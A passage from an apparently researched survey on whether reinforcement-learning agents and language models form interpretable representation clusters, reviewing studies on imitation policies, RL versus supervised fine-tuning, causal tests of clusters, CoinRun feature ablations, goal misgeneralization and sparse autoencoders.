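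They first divided the expert's movements into five groups with k-means. The CDNV for these groups rose during training, so the representations did not cluster by them. They then classified each image by where the target lay relative to the block, using the signs of two coordinates and a rotation. This gave eight classes, one of which contains all the images in which the block has to move south-west and turn anticlockwise. All three measures fell for these classes, both in this task and in a block-stacking task with 1,000 demonstrations. The representations also clustered by how the block moved next, though these clusters seemed looser.

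This is closer to a semantic cluster than anything in Lunar Lander, because nobody gave the network the eight classes. But it doesn't show that the encodings form eight separate groups. If the encoder recorded the two coordinates and the rotation, each spread evenly between −1 and 1, the encodings would fill a cube evenly. Cutting that cube into eight equal parts gives an average CDNV of about 0.17, even though there are no gaps between them. An encoder that ignored the block's position would have a far higher CDNV, so the value would fall as the encoder learned the coordinates and rotation, even if no separate groups formed. The angles are more informative, because the cosines between the eight class means in the evenly filled cube range from 1/3 to −1 instead of being equal.

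Qi and colleagues also divided the same space into 64 and 216 classes and found somewhat weaker clustering. If each of the eight original classes had collapsed to a point, all the images in a class would have had identical representations, and the finer clusters could not have existed. The encoder must therefore have kept finer differences in position, which the robot presumably needs to push accurately.

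### New data, new clusters

Qi and colleagues then trained one network on five versions of the pushing task in turn, changing the block's colour and shape and adding distracting objects. Each time, clusters tightened on images from the new version and loosened or stopped tightening on images from the old one. Performance on the old version also dropped. The researchers set the schedule, so clusters can re-form when the data changes even if the learner did not cause the change.

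An encoder's existing clusters may also be of little use for a new task. With a frozen encoder pretrained to classify photographs, the policy covered 30.2% of the target area on average, about the same as with a frozen random encoder (30.0%). When the encoders kept learning, the scores rose to 62.8% and 63.7%. Pretraining helped only when the encoder kept learning and the background was cluttered, raising the score from 46.7% to 56.1%.

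With only 100 demonstrations, clustering and performance were both weaker. Qi and colleagues therefore pretrained the encoder for 50 passes to minimise the three clustering measures directly, then trained the whole network normally for another 50. They compared this network with one trained normally for all 100 passes. The blocks were shaped like the letters of "ROBOT", and the scores are again the share of the target area that the block covered.

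| Block | Normal training | Pretrained on target-position classes | Pretrained on next-movement classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 20.2% | 36.0% | 37.8% |
| O | 42.3% | 72.0% | 76.9% |
| B | 38.5% | 50.4% | 48.8% |
| T | 24.1% | 34.7% | 35.1% |

The gains ranged from about 10 to 35 percentage points. They were smaller with another encoder, DINOv2, ranging from almost nothing for the B to about 9 points for the O. On a real robot arm, the pretrained policies succeeded in 21 of 30 trials and the normally trained ones in 13.

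It isn't clear that the clusters caused the improvement. Pretraining used the block's true position to define the classes, and normal training didn't use that information. An encoder pretrained to predict the position as three numbers would make a better comparison, because it would get the same information without being trained to form clusters. Clustering also doesn't guarantee good control. When Qi and colleagues used an LSTM, an older type of decoder, similar clusters formed but the policy performed poorly.

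### Training a language model on its own answers

Developers can also train language models by imitation. In supervised fine-tuning, a pretrained model learns to reproduce example answers, and *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as closely related to behaviour cloning. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes its own answers to problems that a program can check, such as maths questions. A common method, GRPO, has the model answer each question several times and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If one of four answers is right and earns 1 point while the others earn 0, the right answer gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the tokens of the right answer more likely and those of the wrong ones less likely. As the model learns, its answers to the same questions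 change.

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic-Space Exploration and Exploitation in RLVR for LLM Reasoning*, tracked the hidden states of Qwen and Llama models during GRPO training on 8,000 hard maths problems. They measured effective rank with an entropy formula like the one Li and colleagues used, with $p_j$ as each singular value's share of the total. Both models improved, but the rank within a single answer rose in Qwen and fell in Llama. When the researchers averaged each answer's hidden states into one representation and measured the rank across answers to the validation problems, it tended to rise.

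They also measured how the rank grows as an answer gets longer, by comparing the rank at each point with the average rank at earlier points. If the rank is 4, then 6, then 8, the differences are 2 and 3. The average difference, here 2.5, is called the "velocity", and it rose in both models. But wrong answers often had a higher rank and velocity than right ones, so a wider spread of representations isn't necessarily a sign of better reasoning. Right answers had a higher "acceleration", the change from one difference to the next, which is 1 in this example.

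These measurements describe the spread of the representations, not their clusters. They also come from text the model wrote itself, so the rank could change just because the answers did. The rank within an answer can't exceed its number of tokens, so length can also affect it. Li and colleagues found that reinforcement reduced the number of dimensions, but they ran the same kind of text through every checkpoint, so both results could be right.

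### How much does reinforcement change?

The clearest comparison of the two training methods comes from Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*. They trained copies of the same base model on the same dataset, one by supervised fine-tuning and another by reinforcement, and did this for two Qwen models. They then used a crosscoder, a small network that describes the activations of two models with a shared list of components, only a few of which are active at a time. Each component has a separate set of output weights for each model, and its score is

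$$\frac{\|W_{\text{tuned}}\|}{\|W_{\text{base}}\| + \|W_{\text{tuned}}\|}$$

A score of 0.5 means both models use the component equally, and a score near 1 means the component is almost exclusive to the trained model.

With both methods, most components scored about 0.5. Supervised fine-tuning also produced many components with scores above 0.8 and left some that only the base model used, whereas reinforcement produced few at either extreme. After training on maths, the larger model's score on a test of everyday knowledge also fell much further with supervised fine-tuning (from 77.6 to 30.1) than with reinforcement (to 76.1).

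Most of the components the reinforced model uses therefore seem to have existed before reinforcement. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) used principal component analysis and similarly found minimal drift under reinforcement and larger shifts under supervised fine-tuning.

It is less certain how long the changes continue. Shi and colleagues compared the 50 components most specific to the trained model at five checkpoints. Under supervised fine-tuning, many components stayed on the list, while under reinforcement the list changed almost completely from one checkpoint to the next until late in training. But they trained a new crosscoder for each checkpoint, and warn that component numbers need not match between separately trained crosscoders. Reinforcement also produced few strongly specific components, so small differences in score could easily reorder the list.

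In another experiment, Shi and colleagues looked at questions that the reinforced model answered correctly and the base model did not, and found a small set of components that were more active in the reinforced model. On the five tests, strengthening these components in the base model corrected 21% to 38% of the smaller model's mistakes and 13% to 56% of the larger model's. They take this as a sign that the base model already had the knowledge it needed. They may be right, but the base model had got every one of these questions wrong, so changing its answer could only help. On a question with four options, switching at random from the wrong answer to another would be correct a third of the time. Strengthening random components by the same amount would show how much of the gain comes from such switching.

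Researchers still disagree about whether reinforcement mostly sharpens abilities the base model already has or also adds new ones (*Capsule Lens*, 2026). Its effect also depends on the state of the model beforehand. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (Jin, Lv and colleagues, 2025) found that when supervised fine-tuning had made a model worse at an unfamiliar version of a card game, reinforcement could restore much of the lost performance, but not once fine-tuning had severely overfitted the model and pushed its representations far from where they had been.

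The amount of change also depends on how one measures it. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) found that a model's activations before and after supervised fine-tuning had a very high cosine similarity, even though the sparse components that make them up differed considerably. For example, if a representation changes from (10, 1) to (10, −1), the cosine similarity is 0.98, but the second feature has reversed sign.

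A model's behaviour can also change without a change in its representations. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) trained models on an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned them on text that left out some of its rules. The models soon stopped using the missing rules, but their representations of those rules remained intact at first and faded only much later.

### Is it the reward or the data?

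Reinforcement differs from supervised fine-tuning in both its objective and its data. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, separated some of these differences by training a language model on science questions in four ways. The model learned either from its own answers or from a fixed set, and either from correct answers alone or from incorrect ones as well. Whether or not it learned from incorrect answers, it kept more of its earlier skills and its outputs changed less when it learned from its own answers than from the fixed set.

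Training a model on its own answers may change it less than training it on a fixed dataset, because the model already gives those answers a high probability. Suppose a question has two correct answers, to which the base model gives probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, and the remaining 0.5 goes to wrong answers. Training only on the model's own correct answers changes the two probabilities to 0.8 and 0.2, while training on a fixed dataset that always contains the second answer changes them to 0 and 1. The Kullback-Leibler divergence of the new probabilities from the old is 0.69 in the first case and 2.30 in the second, although both models now always answer correctly.

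The benefit doesn't seem to require data that changes during training; the content of the data was apparently more important. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a network on a fixed set of outputs from another network that had already learned by reinforcement, and it retained as much as the reinforced network did. In a small task with images of digits, they even constructed fixed labels that caused less forgetting than reinforcement.

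These experiments measured skills and outputs, and clusters may not behave the same way. In the digit task, the divergence between the old and new outputs predicted forgetting much better ($R^2 = 0.96$) than the change in hidden activations did (0.52 to 0.55, depending on the measure).

### Four cases compared

| Case | Source of data | Stability of targets | What is known about cluster formation |
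|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | A fixed set of labelled photographs | Fixed | Clusters form by class and keep tightening until training ends |
| Imitation policy | A fixed recording of an expert | Fixed | Clusters form by action or by the target's relative position, and re-form when researchers change the data |
| Agent trained from scratch | Its own play, which changes with its policy | Values change with the policy, and often with the network's own estimates | States group by value or action, but sharp boundaries have mostly appeared with added losses; the effect of moving data is untested |
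| Language model trained by reinforcement | Its own answers to a fixed set of questions | The checker is fixed, but an answer's advantage depends on the model's other answers | Most components predate reinforcement; studies measure drift and rank more than clusters |

Imitation policies form clusters related to control, so a sequential task with fixed data is enough to produce them. Language models can keep most of their existing representation when trained with a reward on data that changes as they learn. These cases leave open how changing data affects an agent that starts from random weights. Testing this would require training the same network on the same game twice, once from its own experience and once from a fixed record of that experience, and comparing the clusters. No such study seems to have appeared.

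### The missing experiment

Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) ran a closely related experiment in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, but they measured performance, not clusters. They trained pairs of agents with a variant of DQN, starting each agent from different random weights. Both agents in a pair learned from the same batches of data in the same order, but only one, the active agent, generated that data by playing. Across 57 Atari games, the passive agent generally played much worse. After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of states on average.

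Both agents received the same changing stream of data, so changes in the data can't explain this gap. The targets explain little of it, since the passive agent still failed in all but the easiest games when it used the active agent's targets. Ostrovski and colleagues suggest that the passive network overestimates actions that are rare in the data. An active agent that overestimates an action will try it and learn from the result, but a passive agent can't. When 10% to 20% of the passive agent's data came from its own play, the gap shrank substantially, and at 50% it disappeared.

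They also copied a trained agent and kept training the copy on a frozen replay memory. The copy's performance declined, even though it started with a good policy. In another test, a passive agent that shared the active agent's earlier layers and trained only its own final linear layer played as well as the active agent. The active agent's representation was therefore good enough for learning a good policy from recorded data. This doesn't show that a passive agent forms different clusters, because training only the last layer also leaves the agent less freedom to make errors.

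To test the clusters, one could train three networks of the same design on Ninja, with no clustering loss. The first would learn from its own play with DQN, which can also learn from recorded data. The second would receive the same batches in the same order, as in Ostrovski and colleagues' experiment. The third would train on the complete record of the first network's play, shuffled so that early and late frames were mixed throughout. It would see the same frames overall, but their distribution would not change during training.

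The networks would need different starting weights, because two networks with the same weights and the same updates would stay identical. The researcher should therefore repeat the experiment with several seeds and compare active agents with one another to see how much their clusters differ by chance. At matching checkpoints, every encoder would process the same frames from new levels, and the game program would label the situation in each frame. The researcher could then compare silhouette scores for those situations and count how many pairs of frames the networks group the same way.

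If the clusters in the network trained on shuffled data matched those in the active agents as closely as the active agents' clusters matched one another, changes in the data during training would have had little effect on which clusters formed. If only the network trained on shuffled data differed from the active agents, the order of the data would be the likely cause. If the network trained on data in the original order differed, that would instead suggest that the cause was the agent's ability to act on its own mistakes.

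## What can clusters tell us about how an agent decides?

Training the same network on live and recorded play would show which clusters an agent forms, but not whether the agent uses them. A cluster explains an agent's behaviour only if three things are true:

- Grouping: the representations of certain frames lie close together.
- Naming: a person can describe what those frames have in common.
- Use: the agent's choice of action depends on the frame being in that group.

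A silhouette score measures grouping, and the 15 people who rated clips for Zhang and colleagues judged the names. Neither tells us about use.

### A clear cluster with no effect

Two of the eight Ninja clusters contain high jumps, one with the ledge below in sight and the other with it out of sight. Suppose the agent's representation has only two features. The first is $x$, and the second is 0 when the ledge is in sight and 6 when it isn't. Suppose also that the policy depends only on $x$ and steers right with probability $\sigma(2x)$, where $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability.

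| Frame (invented) | Ledge below | Features | Probability of steering right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | In sight | (−1, 0) | 12% |
| B | In sight | (1, 0) | 88% |
| C | Out of sight | (−1, 6) | 12% |
| D | Out of sight | (1, 6) | 88% |

The two clusters are well separated, with a silhouette score of 0.68, and anyone who watched the clips could name them. But a frame's cluster doesn't help predict which way the agent will steer, and moving a frame from one cluster to the other wouldn't change that choice. The network might have the second feature because its value estimate depends on it, or because nothing in training pushed the network to remove it.

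A successful probe doesn't show that the agent uses the concept to decide, either. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that the probe may even be responding to something that only correlates with the concept.

Even a nearly perfect score doesn't show that a probe has detected an agent's decision rather than its input. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) studied language-model agents that either act on a request or ask the user to clarify it. Probes predicted this choice from the activations with an AUC of about 1.0, where AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. But for one family of models, a classifier given only the content of the prompt reached 0.93 to 0.99. The equivalent check for a game agent would be to test how well clusters of raw pixels predict its actions.

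An agent can also depend on activations that nobody has named. In *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), only some of the units in one layer of a Pong agent were active. Removing them dropped the score to −21, the worst possible, whether the layer had one active unit or 64. This shows that the agent needs those units, but not what they represent. If all the other units are silent, removing the active ones gives the later layers the same input for every frame, so we would expect the agent to fail whatever the units represent.

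### How to test whether an agent uses a cluster

One test is to edit a frame, for example by removing the carrot from a frame of Jumper, and see whether its cluster and the agent's action change. There are four possible results: both change, only the cluster changes, only the action changes, or neither changes.

| | Action changes | Action stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| **Cluster changes** | Both depend on the object, but the action may not depend on the cluster | The encoder registers the object, but this choice doesn't depend on it |
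| **Cluster stays the same** | The cluster is too broad to explain this choice | Neither depends on the object, at least in this frame |

Even the result in the top left cell, which researchers hope for, doesn't settle the question, because removing the carrot changes pixels that could affect the cluster through one set of features and the action through another.

A more direct test leaves the frame alone and changes the representation. Let $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ be the average representations of clusters A and B. The researcher takes a frame from A, shifts its representation to

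$$h' = h + \alpha\,(\mu_B - \mu_A)$$

and lets the rest of the network compute an action. With $\alpha = 1$, a frame at the centre of A moves to the centre of B. If the agent uses the clusters, it should now behave as it normally does in B. In the invented example, the shift from one kind of high jump to the other is (0, 6), which has no effect because the policy ignores the second feature.

Replacing the whole representation with that of a frame from B would be a mistake. The later layers receive no other input, so the agent would always choose the action for that frame, even if the clusters were meaningless. A large enough shift in any direction may also disrupt the agent, so the researcher should compare the result with those of random shifts of the same size, as Bush and colleagues did when they altered a Sokoban agent's plans. The researcher should also check that the new behaviour is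 typical of B and not just different.

Some methods of altering activations can't make this shift. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), a study of robot control, steers by multiplying the strength of features that are already active. If B depends on a feature that is zero in A, multiplying it has no effect.

The test is easiest when the agent has explicit groups built in. *Prism* (2026) describes a board-game agent with a layer that assigns each position to a concept. The researchers replaced the concept in each of 500 positions with five alternatives in turn, which changed the agent's move in 69.4% of the 2,500 cases. In half of the positions, at least 80% of the replacements changed the move. In other positions, replacements rarely changed it, apparently because there were few sensible moves.

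They also made the agent play random legal moves whenever it was in a given concept. Doing this for the most common concept, which covered 33.0% of the agent's decisions, lowered its win rate by 9.4 percentage points. Doing it for another concept, which covered 15.4%, lowered the win rate by 48.2 points. How often a concept occurs is therefore a poor guide to its importance. But this test measures how much good moves matter in those positions, and the win rate would fall by the same amount if the agent chose its moves without using the concepts.

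The policy in Zhang and colleagues' agent receives the cluster number as part of its input, so a researcher could run a test like the one with replaced concepts by keeping the frame and changing only the number. The result would apply only to agents with the module.

### Blinding an agent to one kind of hazard

One of the best early tests of this kind used features instead of clusters. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) trained a PPO agent on CoinRun for about two billion steps, until it failed about one level in 200. They studied the third of the agent's five convolutional layers, which outputs 32 numbers for each position in the picture.

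For a few thousand frames, they estimated how much each of the 32 numbers contributed to the agent's value estimate. They then searched the space of those numbers for a few directions that accounted for most of the contributions. To name each direction, they looked at the patches of screen that activated it most strongly. Some directions responded to coins, some to buzzsaws and some to enemies moving left.

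To test the names, they edited the network so that the next layer no longer received anything along a chosen direction $v$. Multiplying by the following matrix has this effect:

$$P = I - \frac{v v^{\top}}{\|v\|^2}$$

For example, if $v$ is (1, 0, 0), the activations (5, 2, 1) become (0, 2, 1). The researchers then tested each network on 10,000 levels and recorded what caused the failures.

| Network | Failed at a buzzsaw | Failed at an enemy moving left | Failed at an enemy moving right | Other failures |
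|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Blinded to buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Blinded to enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |

This is strong evidence that the names are right and that the agent uses what they describe, because each edit mainly increased the failures we would expect from the name. Failures at enemies moving right also rose after the second edit, perhaps because enemies can turn around.

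The edit did not completely stop the agent from detecting buzzsaws, however. When the researchers made buzzsaws invisible in the game, the original network failed at them in 32.20% of levels, so the edit produced only about 39% of the possible increase in failures. The network must have had other ways of detecting them. So if removing a feature or cluster has little effect, the agent may still be using the concept by other means.

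The names were also inexact. When the agent was moving right at full speed, the direction for coins responded strongly to a square in the corner of the screen that shows the agent's speed. In one frame, a yellow-brown shape in the background raised the agent's estimated chance of success from 95% to 98%, apparently because the network misidentified it as a coin.

Hilton and colleagues found that they could name features only if the agent had trained on many levels. They trained two networks for each number of levels, and two researchers separately judged whether the features made sense. The following table shows their average results.

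| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20.0% |
| 300 | 67.3% | 12.8% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14.4% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35.0% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68.1% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 84.7% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 83.8% |

When trained on only 100 levels, the agent seemed to have memorised how many steps remained in each one, and its features focused on irrelevant background objects. Clusters from such an agent might correspond to places in particular levels. This is less of a risk for Zhang and colleagues' agents, which were trained on unlimited levels.

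The percentages are rough because judging whether a feature is interpretable is subjective. For one network trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. The researchers could also sometimes guess how many levels a network had trained on, and they stopped rating features once the trend seemed clear. Hilton and colleagues call the link between varied training and interpretable features "highly unproven".

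### A coin, a wall or the right-hand side?

A cluster's name can fit every frame an agent saw in training and still be wrong. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), PPO agents trained on CoinRun levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Someone could reasonably name a cluster of frames from the end of the level "reaching the coin", but "reaching the wall" or "moving as far right as possible" would fit every training frame equally well.

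Hilton and colleagues give an example of the problem. Suppose the end of the level should raise the value estimate by 2 percentage points when it comes into view. The network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both versions give the right answer whenever the coin and the wall appear together. But if the coin is in the middle of the level, without the wall in view, the first version adds 1 point and the second adds 3.

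When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. They compared the agent's value estimates for 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin. The estimates were much higher at the end, but the coin made no discernible difference. In Hilton and colleagues' agent, however, coins seemed to raise the estimate. The two studies used different agents, methods and versions of the game, so both results could be right.

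In another test, Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the wall at the end of the level. The value estimate was typically highest just before the wall, where the coin had been in training. If the policy had the same goal, the agent should have stopped there, but it went through the wall all 114 times it reached it. The goal that best describes the value estimates is therefore reaching the wall, while moving right best describes the policy, and neither is the same as reaching the coin.

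The score alone may not show whether an agent is looking for the coin. In *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), an agent trained in the same way kept running past the moved coin, yet still collected it in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent.

Changing the training levels can help distinguish between the possible goals. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate study that replicated the result, trained an agent on levels with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level, and the agent could then handle coins placed anywhere.

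Objects can be as ambiguous as places. Langosco and colleagues trained a maze agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 mazes, so "approaching something yellow" would have been a better name for its behavior than "approaching the line".

Zhang and colleagues' Ninja agent, which mistook a wall for its goal, seems to be a similar case. In the mushroom cluster, they found a frame that had no mushroom, but the agent still kept moving along the ledge. A tighter cluster or a higher rating from human viewers would not have revealed the mistake.

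### Moving the cheese inside the network

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied another network from Langosco and colleagues' work. This one was trained to find a piece of cheese in a maze, and during training the cheese was always in a five-by-five region at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top right. In about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the two, it reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. A simple model using three distances predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy, so the choice was not random.

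A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that roughly follows the layout of the maze. In 11 of the channels, activity was high at the position of the cheese. To test whether the agent used them, Mini and colleagues replaced the activations in these channels with those from a different maze. The agent's preferred action at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the two mazes, compared with 11% when it was in the same place.

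This comparison is convincing because both replacements bring in activations from an unfamiliar maze, but only one changes the cheese's position. In many of the other 60% of cases, the old and new positions may have been in the same direction from the fork. The same design would work for clusters if a researcher swapped part of the representation between two frames in the same cluster, and then between frames in different clusters.

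Mini and colleagues could also redirect the agent by setting one of 32,768 activations to a high value. The agent often went to the corresponding place in the maze, though this worked less well for places far from the usual route to the top right. They measured success by the geometric mean of the probabilities of each correct step, which was 0.647 when they changed one channel and 0.695 when they changed all 11. Moving the real cheese worked better still, so the researchers had found only some of what the agent used to track it, as they had with the buzzsaws.

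### Sparse autoencoders in agents

Much recent work looks for features with sparse autoencoders because of a hypothesis called superposition. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) describes superposition as networks representing more features than they have neurons by giving each feature its own direction. Each neuron then takes part in several features, which makes individual neurons hard to interpret.

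A sparse autoencoder converts the representation $h$ into a longer list $z$, in which nearly all the numbers are zero, and then tries to rebuild $h$ from $z$. A typical loss is

$$\|h - D(z)\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

where $D$ does the rebuilding. The first part of the loss is smaller when the copy is more accurate, and the second is smaller when fewer features are active.

*Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to an agent that plays the Game of Hidden Rules. The agent sorts nine objects into four buckets, and a hidden rule determines which bucket each shape belongs in. The hidden rule is one of two, and no shape belongs in the same bucket under both. The agent's first move is therefore a guess, and if the game rejects it, the other rule must apply.

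Some features had simple descriptions. One was active at the start of episodes when the agent put a circle in bucket 1, which is correct under only one of the rules. These moves succeeded about half the time, as expected from guessing. Another feature was active when the agent correctly put a square in bucket 2.

For each shape and bucket, Tan and colleagues collected the features that were right at least 80% of the time when active. On average, at least one feature in the collection was active in 78.5% of the decisions that involved the shape, and in all of those that involved the bucket. But when any feature in a bucket's collection was active, the agent chose that bucket only 51.3% of the time. A collection can be less precise than its members because they can be wrong on different decisions. Suppose four features are all active on the same 100 correct decisions, and each is also active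 on 25 wrong ones that the others are not. Each feature is right 80% of the time, but the collection is right only 50% of the time.

This is good evidence that the features match actions, but not that the agent uses them to choose its moves, because Tan and colleagues did not switch any features off to see whether the moves changed. They also trained the autoencoder partly to predict the agent's scores for each action, which encourages its features to match actions. Some of the representations came from the point where the agent chooses a bucket, so they must contain information about the choice.

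Researchers have also applied sparse autoencoders to models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) gives the usual reason for using them, which is that a single quantity, such as the movement of the gripper, is spread over several numbers in the representation. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) used 2,048 features and 500 recorded task attempts to look for patterns that accompany success or failure. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) warns against assuming that the features will be perfectly separate, because robot policies need not form clean, transferable concepts.

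Knowing that a feature matches a concept isn't enough to predict what removing it will do. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compared a probe's estimate of a feature's importance in language models with an estimate of the effect of removing the feature. For GPT-2 and two Gemma models, in about a third of the cases that one selection method picked out, the probe implied little or no effect while the other estimate was appreciable.

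### Are clusters the wrong unit?

Some of these results suggest that researchers should look for directions rather than clusters. A frame of CoinRun can contain a coin, a buzzsaw and an enemy at the same time. If an agent represents ten objects that may each be present or absent, there are 1,024 possible combinations. Ten directions can describe them all, but clustering would need a separate cluster for each combination. Many features, such as the distance to the next gap, also vary by degree and have no natural boundaries.

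Mini and colleagues found that directions can combine in this way. They calculated a "cheese vector" by subtracting the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this vector during play made the agent less likely to go to the cheese, and adding a similar vector for the top-right corner made it more likely to go to that corner. Doing both at once produced both effects. A single cluster label can't describe this, because a frame would have to belong to both the "less cheese" and "more corner" groups.

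The vectors didn't work equally well in both directions. Adding the cheese vector didn't make the agent seek cheese more, and subtracting the corner vector didn't make it avoid the corner. The agent's behaviour is therefore not just a sum of adjustable preferences.

The main argument for clusters is that they divide behaviour into stretches a person can follow. In one episode of Ninja, the agent was in the cluster for jumping to a ledge at the same height or lower. When a higher ledge came into view, it switched to the cluster for jumping to a higher one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that labels for these clusters help people anticipate the agent's next move. Someone watching a game can easily keep track of eight labels, but not of the 64 features that could be active at each moment in the robot study.

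Clusters and directions are also compatible. Ten objects, each present or absent, can form 1,024 combinations, but perhaps only a dozen occur often, and each of those would form a cluster. Clusters may describe late layers better than individual features do, since Hilton and colleagues found that the late features in their agent were hard to interpret and seemed to mix several objects.

Sparse autoencoders don't provide a single correct list of units either. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) points out that a feature in one autoencoder may be split across several features in a second autoencoder trained on the same layer from a different random start.

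Whether clusters or directions are more useful probably depends on the purpose. A cluster that predicts what an agent will do is enough for monitoring it in familiar situations, even if the cluster plays no part in the decision. To change the agent's behaviour, or to predict it when the coin is no longer by the wall, we need to know what the decision depends on. The successful interventions in CoinRun and the maze used directions, and nobody seems to have shown that intervening on clusters works in an ordinary agent.

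### When can researchers reuse a label?

A cluster's label at one checkpoint may be wrong at the next, because clusters can move or exchange members. To check, a researcher can save a set of labelled frames and run them through the new network. Suppose 200 of these frames are labelled "touching the mushroom", and 180 of them fall into one new cluster. If that cluster contains 300 of the saved frames in total, only 60% of them have the old label, so the cluster needs a new name even though it contains most of the "touching the mushroom" frames.

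If a cluster's label is supposed to explain decisions, matching clusters should share members and also affect behaviour in the same way. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* tests whether two features match by removing each one and comparing the effects on the network's output. Researchers could similarly test clusters from two checkpoints by making the same shift between clusters in each and checking that the agent's behaviour changes in the same way.

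Zhang and colleagues say that their clusters become ambiguous when the policy is far from optimal. An agent that performs poorly may therefore not have groups that people can label reliably, so labels from early checkpoints may not be worth keeping.

A label is also untested in situations the agent never visits. Zhang and colleagues' module labels every frame, even a completely unfamiliar one. One precaution is to leave a frame unlabelled if its representation is far from those of all the labelled frames. This won't always help, because an encoder that does not encode the coin will represent a frame with a moved coin much like a familiar one.

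To cover more situations in CoinRun, Zhang and colleagues had the agent choose a random action 20% of the time while they collected frames for their maps. The random actions take the agent to places it would normally avoid, but they can't produce a level with the coin in the middle, which requires changing the game.

Agents that learn by different methods need different labels, even in the same game. In Halvagal and colleagues' maze, a DQN group might be labelled "ten squares from the goal", and a PPO group "turn left here". Using the DQN labels for the PPO agent would give squares that need different actions the same label. The CoinRun agent that ran through the wall suggests that even a single agent may need two sets of labels, one for its value estimates and one for its policy. Researchers should therefore note which output they tested each label on.
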